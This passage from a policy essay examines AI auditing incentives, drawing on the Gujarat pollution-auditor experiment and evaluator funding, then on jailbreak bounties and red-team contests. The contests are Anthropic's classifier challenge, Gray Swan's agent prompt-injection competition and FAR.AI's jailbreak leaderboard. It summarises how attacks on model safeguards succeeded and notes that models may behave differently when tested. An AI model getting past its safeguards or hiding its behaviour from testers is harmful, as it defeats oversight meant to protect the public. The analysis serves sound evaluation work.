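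The dispute matters for Illinois because replacing a strong state audit with a weaker federal one could leave developers with less scrutiny. The industry would prefer one national rule. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA warned that conflicting state requirements are especially expensive for smaller businesses (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His point is weaker for frontier audits than for most AI rules, since a company that spends $1 billion on AI development can afford to comply with more than one state's requirements. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

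### Private verifiers with a public licence

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed the idea behind the bill in 2023. In their "regulatory markets", the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way of meeting them. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* argues that such a market would attract people whom the government couldn't otherwise use, including former engineers from the big AI companies, insurance veterans and staff from the world's AI safety institutes. Each private regulator would then build a track record.

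CAISI's troubles in 2026 strengthen this argument, because several private firms would be harder to silence than one small government office. The firms could also change their methods without waiting for new legislation, which is a large part of the advocacy group Fathom's case for the bill.

The government would keep control through its power to revoke licences. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified lacked adequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. This would give IVOs a strong reason to document the problems they find. It would also make them far more accountable than today's evaluators, who usually risk nothing worse than embarrassment for a wrong finding.

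But a track record takes a long time to build when the thing to prevent is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the models a careful verifier approves have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the models a careless verifier approves have a 2% chance. After five years, the careful verifier would have about a 98% chance of a clean record, and the careless one about 90%. The government would have to judge them on near misses and the quality of their work, which would require skilled examiners of its own. Licensing therefore reduces the government's shortage of experts but doesn't end it.

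In the meantime, developers would choose among the licensed firms, and they might prefer lenient ones. Competition improves a product when buyers want quality, but a developer in a hurry to launch may want a quick, easy approval. A firm that wrote harsh reports might lose all its clients, even if it kept its licence.

It will also be hard to find verifiers who are both skilled and independent. The bill would require IVOs to show that they are independent of the AI industry, but its supporters expect them to recruit from that industry. IVOs could do both if former employees gave up their shares and stayed away from their old companies, but the pool of such people is small. The bill would also have Congress's audit office report every year on whether IVOs remained independent.

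Political capture is possible too. The Commerce Secretary, whose department ordered Fable 5 offline in June, would appoint the official who grants and revokes the licences. Expert panels would advise on licences, but a verifier that had approved an unpopular company's model might reasonably worry about losing its licence.

Industry critics complain instead that the audits would be too intrusive. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules in the June draft that preceded the bill. The bill's provisions for on-site review and confidentiality address much of that concern. The draft's liability shield for verifiers, which IAPP's *A view from DC* describes, deserved more criticism. Some protection might persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but a verifier that nobody can sue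 has less reason to avoid careless reports.

Under both the existing audit laws and the FRONTIER Act, the company being audited would still choose its auditor and would normally pay the fee.

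## Who pays the auditor: an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, but it's hard to measure how much this affects its findings. Measuring it requires changing who pays for some audits, leaving the rest alone, and finding out independently what the auditors should have reported. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, did this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

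### Audits at half the cost of the work

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory in the study hired and paid a private firm to do its audit. The firm was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

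The system had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. A factory that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

Hardly anyone trusted the audit results. Factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, although the work would have cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant. Some people in the trade said a report could cost as little as $200. Auditors who charged so little were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

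### The new rules

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 for new audit rules in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones.

At the treated plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, so factories could no longer choose or replace their auditors. The auditors received a flat fee of about $900 per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew their readings might be checked, but not when or where.

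In the second year the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. They scored each auditor on the gap between its readings and the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per plant, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

Near the end of that year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that they might. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution under both systems.

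### What the auditors had been reporting

The old system looks worst for suspended particulate matter, the fine particles in boiler smoke. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, and 73% of all their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the repeat measurements, only 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were over the limit.

The cluster of readings just under the limit appeared in the auditors' reports but not in the repeat measurements. If factories had adjusted their equipment to just meet the limit, it would have appeared in both, so the auditors were very probably making numbers up. They also reported some very clean plants as barely compliant, perhaps because inventing an unremarkable number took less work than documenting a low one.

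The table gives the results for all pollutants, followed by the cluster in the particulate readings.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat measurements | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

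Under the old rules, about 29% of readings were false reports of compliance. The new rules cut that share by about 80%. We can estimate $c$, the share of false claims that a checker catches, by assuming that auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty. On that assumption, they caught about 35% of violations under the old rules and 86% under the new ones. The share of approved readings that were false fell from about 34% to 8%.

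Auditors also understated pollution levels. Under the old rules their readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the repeat measurements, and the reform removed nearly 70% of that gap. Factories may have caused some of the gap, because auditors arranged their visits in advance and a plant could run its boilers more gently that day, much as an AI model may behave better when it recognises a test. But this wouldn't explain the cluster of readings under the limit. It also can't easily explain the improvement, since plants with stricter auditors had more reason to reduce their emissions for the visit.

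In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and these firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the treated plants than at the control plants. After adjusting for the pollution actually present, the difference was in the same direction but too imprecisely estimated to be conclusive. Still, the results suggest that many auditors could do honest work and did so when the terms of the job changed.

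The new rules also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treated plants than at the others. Giving less weight to a few extremely high readings from plants under the old rules lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution.

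The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. A factory slightly over the limit faced little risk of punishment after an honest audit. The regulator closed plants, threatened to close them or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

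The reform also did nothing about factories that avoided audits. Around 30% of factories filed no report in a given year, with no significant difference between the two groups. Some had closed or disputed that they needed an audit, but others took the risk of not filing, as some New York employers may have done with the city's hiring law.

### Which change made the difference?

The experiment can't show which change made the difference. Every treated plant got random assignment, a flat fee from the pool and the chance of a repeat measurement together, and 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, they could look for a lenient one even if a pool paid the fee, and a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite some repeat measurements. Higher pay alone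 might only increase the profits of an auditor who still measured nothing.

Only the accuracy bonus started at a different time. Reported pollution at the treated plants had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations as the bonus began, with no similar jump at the other plants. This suggests the bonus worked, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They had also just shown auditors how their first-year readings scored, which might have made the auditors more careful even without the money.

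The evidence that the repeat measurements improved reporting is weaker. After a surprise visit to a plant under the old rules, that plant's auditor tended to report more accurately at other plants under those rules, probably because it realised that someone might check those too.

So a government that copied only the central pool might get most of the 80% fall in false reports, or almost none of it.

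### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's audits were failing even though the state already had certified auditors, rotation and the threat of removal. Those safeguards resemble much of what American lawmakers have adopted or proposed for AI auditors. Some of the new rules also ban fees that depend on the findings, but a client can create much the same incentive by hiring a different auditor the next year. The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that an AI auditor's certificate means little unless someone checks the auditor's work and the auditor's next job doesn't depend on pleasing the client.

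Checking an AI auditor's work is much harder than checking a pollution auditor's. A second team can take a reading from the same wastewater pipe and compare it with the auditor's, but no instrument measures how dangerous a model is. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted cheating.

A second evaluator could still rerun a sample of the first one's tests. This would expose invented or careless results, which was the main use of the repeat measurements in Gujarat. It wouldn't show whether the tests were valid, since a model that behaves differently when it detects a test could produce misleading results for both evaluators. Paying evaluators to agree with each other could make their reports less reliable, because the safest way to earn the bonus would be to report whatever the other evaluator was likely to find.

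Planted faults are a better substitute. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. The auditing games described earlier already work this way. A regulator could occasionally mix a model with a known fault into an auditor's real work and base part of the auditor's pay on whether it finds the fault. The auditor might learn to spot planted faults and still miss accidental ones, but the test would at least catch an auditor that had stopped looking.

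Random assignment would also be difficult for AI. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year, all doing roughly the same job, and more wanted to take part than the researchers needed. AI has only a few dozen evaluators, with very different skills, and a random draw could send a biology specialist to examine a company's monitoring software. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as it would with a frontier developer. A public body could choose a suitable evaluator and assign it to a developer for a few years. This would stop developers from choosing their own evaluators, which probably matters more than making the choice random. But the body would also need other qualified people to check the evaluator's work, and there may not be enough of them.

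Reputation is one reason to expect better from AI evaluators than from Gujarat's pollution auditors. Few people outside Gujarat would have recognised a local auditor's name, while one clearly dishonest report could ruin METR. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have more reason to protect their reputations in a market with few firms, but point out that American credit rating and accounting firms failed badly even though a few firms dominated both industries.

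The experiment also doesn't show that pay distorts AI evaluations as much as it distorted pollution audits. The Gujarat auditors were apparently selling invented numbers for less than it would cost to take real measurements, and nobody has produced evidence of anything comparable in AI. Bias among AI evaluators would more likely affect which questions they ask, how long they keep looking and how they word an ambiguous result, and it would be much harder to detect.

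### Evaluators that refuse developers' money

METR tries to avoid the problem by refusing payment. It says it took none from OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in line with its standard policy. It relies on foundations and individual donors, and earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI. METR says on its website that it can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

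But METR accepts a lot of free computing from developers. OpenAI's credits for the Hugging Face investigation were worth roughly the estimated cost of a basic audit. Free credits are less worrying than cash because they can't pay salaries and an evaluator has to run the developer's models somehow, but a developer can still withdraw them.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage co-founded after leaving OpenAI, has a similar rule. It accepts API credits but no cash from frontier developers, according to *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with him. Unlike METR, it takes money from the developers' employees, who gave part of the $7.5 million it had raised by its launch in January 2026, The Decoder reports. Brundage says these employees know about their companies' hidden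 problems and want more accountability.

That may well be true of the people who chose to give. But employees often own shares in their company, so they could lose money if an audit went badly. AVERI can have a looser rule than METR because it is a think tank that works on how auditing should be done. If it started to judge particular companies, donations from their staff would be a much more serious problem.

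Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI benchmarks, accepts money from AI developers and discloses it. Its *Support us* page lists work for OpenAI, including developing the mathematics test FrontierMath, and model evaluations for Google DeepMind. The page may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Disclosure lets readers judge for themselves, but Epoch still has just as much to lose if it upsets a client.

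### Anthropic pays Accenture

Anthropic, by contrast, announced on 18 September 2026 that it would pay its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, directly. The two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this work. The direct payment was apparently a temporary arrangement. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic wants governments or a shared pool to provide the money in the long run.

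A pool would solve only part of the problem with Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Even if a government paid Accenture's evaluators, a report that they had found a serious fault in Claude could embarrass Accenture's consultants, who might have recently recommended Claude to a client.

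Evidence from finance suggests that such ties matter. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

The open letter on evaluators' independence came out on the day of Anthropic's announcement. It sets three minimum conditions on commercial ties, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator "should not have other significant commercial business with them", and it should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

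Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business, and it's hard to see how it could meet that condition without giving up work that is probably worth far more to it than evaluation. It might separate its evaluators from the rest of the firm. Since the arrangement isn't exclusive, it could also evaluate Anthropic's competitors, which would make it less dependent on any one developer. Both steps would help, but neither would meet the condition as written.

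The letter's conditions would still let a developer choose an evaluator and pay it an ordinary fee. In Gujarat, that arrangement was enough to produce false reports on a large scale. A stricter rule would have been hard to defend in 2026, because there was no common fund to replace the fees and few evaluators could work without them.

### Donors have preferences too

Evaluators that refuse developers' money need other funding, and donors can withdraw theirs just as clients can. METR's founder, Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR's concern for independence affects which funding it can consider. In practice, it needs donors who will fund research on AI risk and ask for nothing in return, and many of them presumably give because they think the risk is serious. An evaluator that kept finding little to worry about might struggle to get its grants renewed, so donations could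 bias its findings towards alarm, as fees could towards reassurance.

Some critics suspect the opposite bias. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This answers only part of the objection, since someone can have a large stake in Anthropic without working there.

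METR reached fairly reassuring conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's misalignment risk, which gives some reason to doubt that donors dictate its findings. METR's *Why donate?* also highlights an experiment in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them, a result that doesn't make AI look more threatening. But donors could still subtly influence what METR chooses to study.

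METR has several donors, so it can survive losing one. Evaluators with different kinds of funding have different biases, so agreement between a donor-funded group and a paid firm is more convincing than agreement between two firms paid by the same developer.

Paying auditors from a shared pool would reduce their dependence on both clients and donors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* models its proposal on the TÜV, the German inspection bodies that began when more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Because the association had to pay for explosions, it had a good reason to want strict inspectors. AI insurers could have the same reason if they covered enough of the damage.

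Finding people to carry out audits and getting them access to developers would probably be harder than paying them. If Anthropic spends its $1 billion evenly, at $200 million a year, it could fund more than 300 basic audits a year at the cost that Brundage and colleagues estimate. Gujarat's regulator required factories to admit whichever auditor the researchers assigned, but an AI developer can still turn away an evaluator that doesn't need its money.

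## Prizes for breaking safeguards: bug bounties and public contests

In a bug bounty, a developer pays outsiders only for the faults they find. This reverses the incentive of Gujarat's auditors, who could expect more work if they found nothing wrong. Software companies have long paid hackers this way, and AI developers now do the same for people who get past a model's safeguards. A public contest adds a deadline and some competition. Both can draw on far more people than work at the few dozen organisations that evaluate AI professionally.

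The developer usually still writes the rules, decides what counts as a fault and pays the winners. If nobody wins, it can announce that hundreds of people attacked the model and failed. Those failed attacks may be good evidence that the safeguards hold or hardly any evidence.

### Anthropic's bounty and its public challenge

Anthropic has used both a bug bounty and a public contest to test its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. It trained them on artificial examples, which Claude helped generate from a written list of allowed content, such as recipes for mustard, and forbidden content, such as recipes for mustard gas.

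Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first test, in which the company invited independent jailbreakers to attack a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that got detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none of them found a universal jailbreak.

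The prototype would have been hard to sell because it refused too many harmless questions and cost a lot to run. Anthropic reworked it and ran an automated test of the new version with 10,000 artificial attacks. The success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The new version increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38%, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7% to computing costs. Anthropic claimed only that no single method of attack would work on every harmful request, since about 440 of the attacks still succeeded.

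From 3 to 10 February 2025 Anthropic let anyone attack a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This time there were eight levels, each with one question, mainly about chemical weapons, and participants had to pass them in order. There was no prize at first, but on the third day Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

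The safeguards held for five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants, one of them a team of two, passed all eight levels. Anthropic decided that the team had used a universal jailbreak. It called another participant's method borderline, partly because it involved feeding the model parts of an answer. The other two had used several separate jailbreaks, according to *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, an account by HackerOne, the bounty platform that worked on the challenge. Anthropic paid all four a total of $55,000, $25,000 more than it had promised.

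The prizes cost less than a fifth of Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate for a basic audit, and the challenge produced a clear counterexample within a week. But if Anthropic had closed it after five days, the company could have truthfully reported a second test in which nobody won.

Anthropic also controlled the judging. An automated grader, a version of Claude, compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic later estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. This is a low error rate, and most people who ran into the problem tried again. But one wrong refusal could change the main result of a contest that depends on a single success, so Anthropic was right to regrade the two participants who had got stuck on the last question.

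### What 3,000 hours without a success prove

Suppose that attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour of work. The chance that they find none in $T$ hours is

$$P(\text{none})=e^{-\lambda T}.$$

If participants found universal jailbreaks at an average rate of one per 1,000 hours or more, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours would be at most $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. So the invited bounty gives a 95% upper bound of about one per 1,000 hours. In general, finding none in $T$ hours gives a 95% upper bound of roughly $3/T$ per hour, which statisticians call the rule of three.

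This bound is useful, but a small team could still succeed within weeks. Ten people working 40 hours a week would put in 1,000 hours in two and a half weeks. To lower the bound to one success per 10,000 hours, Anthropic would have needed 30,000 hours without one.

The public challenge shows how easily a bounty can find nothing by luck. It produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours of work. If that was the true rate for the prototype too, the invited bounty still had a 44% chance of finding nothing, so the two results are compatible.

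Even the 3,700-hour figure depends on who counts as a participant. It covers only the 339 people who passed at least one question, because Anthropic wanted to see how the system did against people with some jailbreaking experience. Altogether, 13,960 people spent more than 10,000 hours on the demo. Dividing the one success by all of those hours makes the safeguards look almost three times as strong, but only because it adds the time of people who never passed a question.

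The assumption of a constant rate is also wrong in several ways, and most of them make a null result weaker.

People differ enormously in skill, and a serious attacker would hire experts. Suppose experts put in only 150 of the 3,000 hours and everyone else had practically no chance of success. Then only those 150 hours are evidence about what experts can do, and the upper bound for them is one jailbreak per 50 hours.

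One long effort can also find attacks that many short ones miss. The 183 invited participants averaged about 16 hours each. If finding an attack takes 100 hours of learning what the filters react to, 183 people who each stop after 16 hours will never find it, however many hours they spend in total. In the public challenge, all four people who passed all the levels finished in the last two of the seven days. The chance of that would be about 0.7% if each had been equally likely to finish on any day, so an hour of effort was worth more on the sixth day than on the first. This suggests that learning mattered, though the late prize announcement and hints passed between participants may explain part of the pattern.

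Money affects who takes part and for how long. The $55,000 averages about $15 an hour across the 339 counted participants, though nearly all of them earned nothing. People who are good at this can earn more elsewhere, so the best may take part only for fun or reputation, or not at all.

Finally, testing hours can be added together only if everyone attacks the same system, so the count restarts with each new model. Anthropic deliberately left its classifiers unchanged during the public challenge. Developers usually can't do this in a standing bounty on a commercial product, because they keep updating the model and its filters. If a developer replaced the filters halfway through a 3,000-hour test, the final version would have faced only 1,500 hours, and its upper bound would be two per 1,000 hours.

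In other respects, there are good reasons to think the contest was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to follow dangerous instructions to find out. Anthropic could also investigate or block a customer who kept setting off its classifiers. Nobody has measured how much easier these differences made the contest. The 95% in the calculation covers only chance, which is probably the smaller part of the uncertainty.

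### 1.8 million attacks on AI agents

A contest with many successes is easier to interpret. Gray Swan and the British AI Security Institute ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) calls it the largest public red-teaming competition up to then. The targets were AI agents built on 22 models, some of them unreleased, from eight developers. Each agent worked in one of 44 simulated settings, with simulated tools and rules it was supposed to follow. Contestants tried, for example, to make it leak private data or carry out a forbidden transaction. They didn't know which model they were attacking.

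Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or roughly one in 29, succeeded. The study reports a higher success rate, 12.7%, because it divides successes by user sessions, and one session can contain many attempts. Attacks hidden in outside material that the agent read, such as a document or a log, worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. All the models failed repeatedly on all the types of behaviour tested, although Anthropic's resisted attacks best.

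These results disprove any claim that one of these agents could not be made to break its rules. They are much weaker evidence of how often that would happen to an ordinary customer, because few customers would face anything like the contest's 2,000 people competing to trick the software. They also don't show how many separate faults there were. The prize pool was $171,800, or less than $3 per successful attack, and part of it rewarded the number of successes, so a contestant who found a trick that worked had a strong reason to reuse it.

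The judging was more independent than in Anthropic's challenge. AI systems gave the first verdict, and contestants could appeal to human experts at the British institute. The appeals presumably came from people whose attacks had been rejected, since contestants had little reason to appeal a success they didn't deserve. Human review would therefore have corrected more wrongful rejections than wrongful acceptances. The researchers did apply a stricter AI judge later, when choosing 4,700 of the best attacks for a permanent set of tests.

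A single attack from this set made models break the rules in 20% to 60% of the behaviours tested. With 10 to 100 attacks, most models failed on nearly all the behaviours. The attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the contest. These attacks had already succeeded once, so an average attack would succeed less often. The researchers keep the set private so that developers can't train their models on it.

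OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped sponsor the contest, and Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to developers. By December 2026 its community had grown to more than 23,000 testers. Gray Swan (2026) says it keeps full editorial control of its public tests and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. Like Epoch, it could still lose clients over its findings. But 62,000 successful attacks would be hard to hide, and that may be one of the better protections a large public contest offers.

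### Looking for faults that experts don't think of

Most jailbreakers look for the same few kinds of harm. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue that a developer's own testers are often too similar to one another, and too attached to the company's list of harms, to find everything that might go wrong for the public. Several of them work at Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that helped organise the exercises described in the paper.

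The first exercise, run with NIST, the US standards agency, in September and October 2024, was open to anyone over 18 living in the United States. The 457 people who enrolled tried to make three models give harmful advice about food, make mistakes in travel plans or reveal the plots of films. The organisers then chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for a second, three-day exercise at a security conference, where they attacked office software from four companies. A third exercise, with the Singapore government, looked for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries and languages.

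Recruiting testers from the public makes good sense for faults such as an insult that only a Thai or Tamil speaker would notice. It makes less sense for weapons, because few members of the public could tell a working recipe from nonsense. Kennedy and colleagues explain how they organised the exercises but give no success rates, so the paper is stronger evidence that such events are practical than that they catch faults other testers miss.

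### The same attacks on four models

A contest can't easily show which developer has the best safeguards, because contestants choose what to attack and get better as they go. In Gray Swan's contest, OpenAI's o3 was added late, and its apparent weakness may partly reflect how much the contestants had learned by then. Having one tester run the same attacks on every model is a better way to compare them.

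FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, did this in July 2026. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 known jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer specified another 500. They used these combinations on requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

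To save money, Timm and colleagues first tested each combination on eight requests in each of the five fields. If it succeeded on at least half in a field, they tested it on 24 new ones, and if it succeeded on half of those, on the full set of 72. They counted it as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one field.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
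|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (Elon Musk's AI company) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The difference between the two pairs is far too large to be due to chance. More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok, even though the expert hadn't tailored them to any one model. This kind of comparison is more informative than most developers' claims, which tend to compare a new model only with its predecessor. Governments can also use it to see which models to worry about, since a terrorist whom Claude refuses can try Grok.

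FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost of breaking a model varied by more than a hundredfold, but that figure compares two different measures. The $58 is the average FAR.AI spent for each jailbreak it found, while the $14,200 comes from a statistical model of an attacker who screens candidates cheaply and then confirms the promising ones. In that statistical model, the median cost for Grok across the five fields is $164, so the gap is at least 87-fold, which is almost as alarming. The announcement also claims that $58 bought an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every field, but the technical report found no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology. Perhaps the attack got some biological answers without reaching 75%.

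The same rule of three applies to the two models that passed, with combinations in place of hours. If 1,000 random combinations include no universal jailbreak, the 95% upper bound on the share that would work is about 0.3%. FAR.AI's techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations, so the random search alone can't rule out 300,000 working jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 within FAR.AI's own collection. The expert's failure makes that many seem unlikely, but that is a judgement about the expert rather than a result of the sampling.

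FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 responses by hand and found that its automated judges had overlooked 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses. Because of the 75% threshold, FAR.AI wouldn't count a method that really worked on 90% of requests, since it would appear to work on only about 69%. The hand-labelled sample also didn't include Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and it contained no confirmed jailbreaks of the older Claude and GPT models, so nobody knows how often the judges would overlook a jailbreak of the models that passed. The ranking is probably right, however, because only an extraordinary difference in the judges' performance across models could explain a result of 448 to none.

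A more serious limitation is that FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, because they cost too much to run at this scale. Cisco's tests of 15 models suggest that including such attacks can change the ranking. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro failed about 18% of single-message attacks but 73% of conversations in which the attacker could adapt. The failure rates of Anthropic's models rose from low single figures to between 11% and 16%. One of Amazon's models did fairly badly on single messages but had the lowest failure rate of all, about 8%, when attackers could adapt. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut its failure rate by more than 40 percentage points, so a score may not apply to every setting of the same model.

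FAR.AI accepts most of this. It calls its standard a minimum and says passing is "not a certificate of safety". In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported a 100% success rate for the British institute's attacks on leading models, although the attacks had become much harder.

### A claim to have broken the models that passed

An individual can challenge a good safety result without organising a contest. In June 2026, the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards and posted its supposed system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Anthropic disputed that the examples showed a real jailbreak of its core safety systems, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. In July, Pliny claimed to have broken models that passed FAR.AI's tests.

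The July claim doesn't necessarily contradict FAR.AI. A skilled person adapts to a model's responses, which FAR.AI's software didn't do, so Pliny could have found something the software would have missed. But to show that a method met FAR.AI's definition, someone would have to run it on the 72 requests in one field and get at least 54 harmful answers, and people who know the subject would ideally check that those answers were useful. A leaked system prompt may embarrass a developer but doesn't help anyone build a weapon, and a few screenshots can show at most that a model sometimes fails.

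The two sides can also mean different things by "universal". Suppose a method has an 80% chance of working on each request, independently of the others, and gets one try at each. FAR.AI would call it a universal jailbreak, but in Anthropic's invited bounty it would have had only about an 11% chance of getting through all ten questions. In June, as Willison (2026) noted, Anthropic called the method that had alarmed the American government "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". That may well have been accurate, but a developer that sets the definition can also decide how hard it is to refute the claim "no universal jailbreak".

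The Frontier Model Forum has since published a draft scale that might make these arguments less heated. It resembles the one Anthropic proposed after the Fable dispute. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the scale scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four points. The most important is how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do. The draft covers cyberattacks. It was open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advised against relying on it before then. A bounty could use such a scale to pay more for worse faults, but outsiders would still need to see enough of the evidence to check the score.

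### Who sees the results?

OpenAI's biology bounties in 2026 required testers to sign non-disclosure agreements, because a working method for getting weapons advice out of a model is dangerous to publish. FAR.AI also left the details of its successful attacks out of its public report and offered the full version to governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers.

But a developer can keep a method secret and still publish the result. After its public challenge, Anthropic reported the number of participants, the hours they spent, the rules, the grader's mistakes and that someone had won. Without such details, outsiders can't do even the crude calculation above. A tester who has signed a broad confidentiality agreement can't supply them, and may be unable to contradict a developer who calls a brief or badly designed test a success.

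Secrecy also lets a developer choose which results to announce. Suppose a developer runs three bounties, each with a 44% chance of finding nothing, as in the earlier example. The chance that at least one finds nothing is about 83%. If the developer announced only that one, the announcement would be true but would mislead people about the model. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this. Developers could easily guard against it by announcing each bounty in advance, with its rules and closing date, and promising to publish the number of successes whatever it is.

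Many people who find faults aren't taking part in a bounty. When they test safeguards through an ordinary account, they look just like people trying to misuse the model. Anthropic describes monitoring for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers as a defence against real attackers, but this monitoring would also catch honest testers. They may lose their accounts, and they may fear a lawsuit if they have broken the terms of service.

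In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow rules on disclosure (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for that work (a technical safe harbour). Because a developer might protect only friendly researchers, they suggest letting independent bodies such as universities help decide who qualifies, or giving researchers a fair way to appeal against a suspension.

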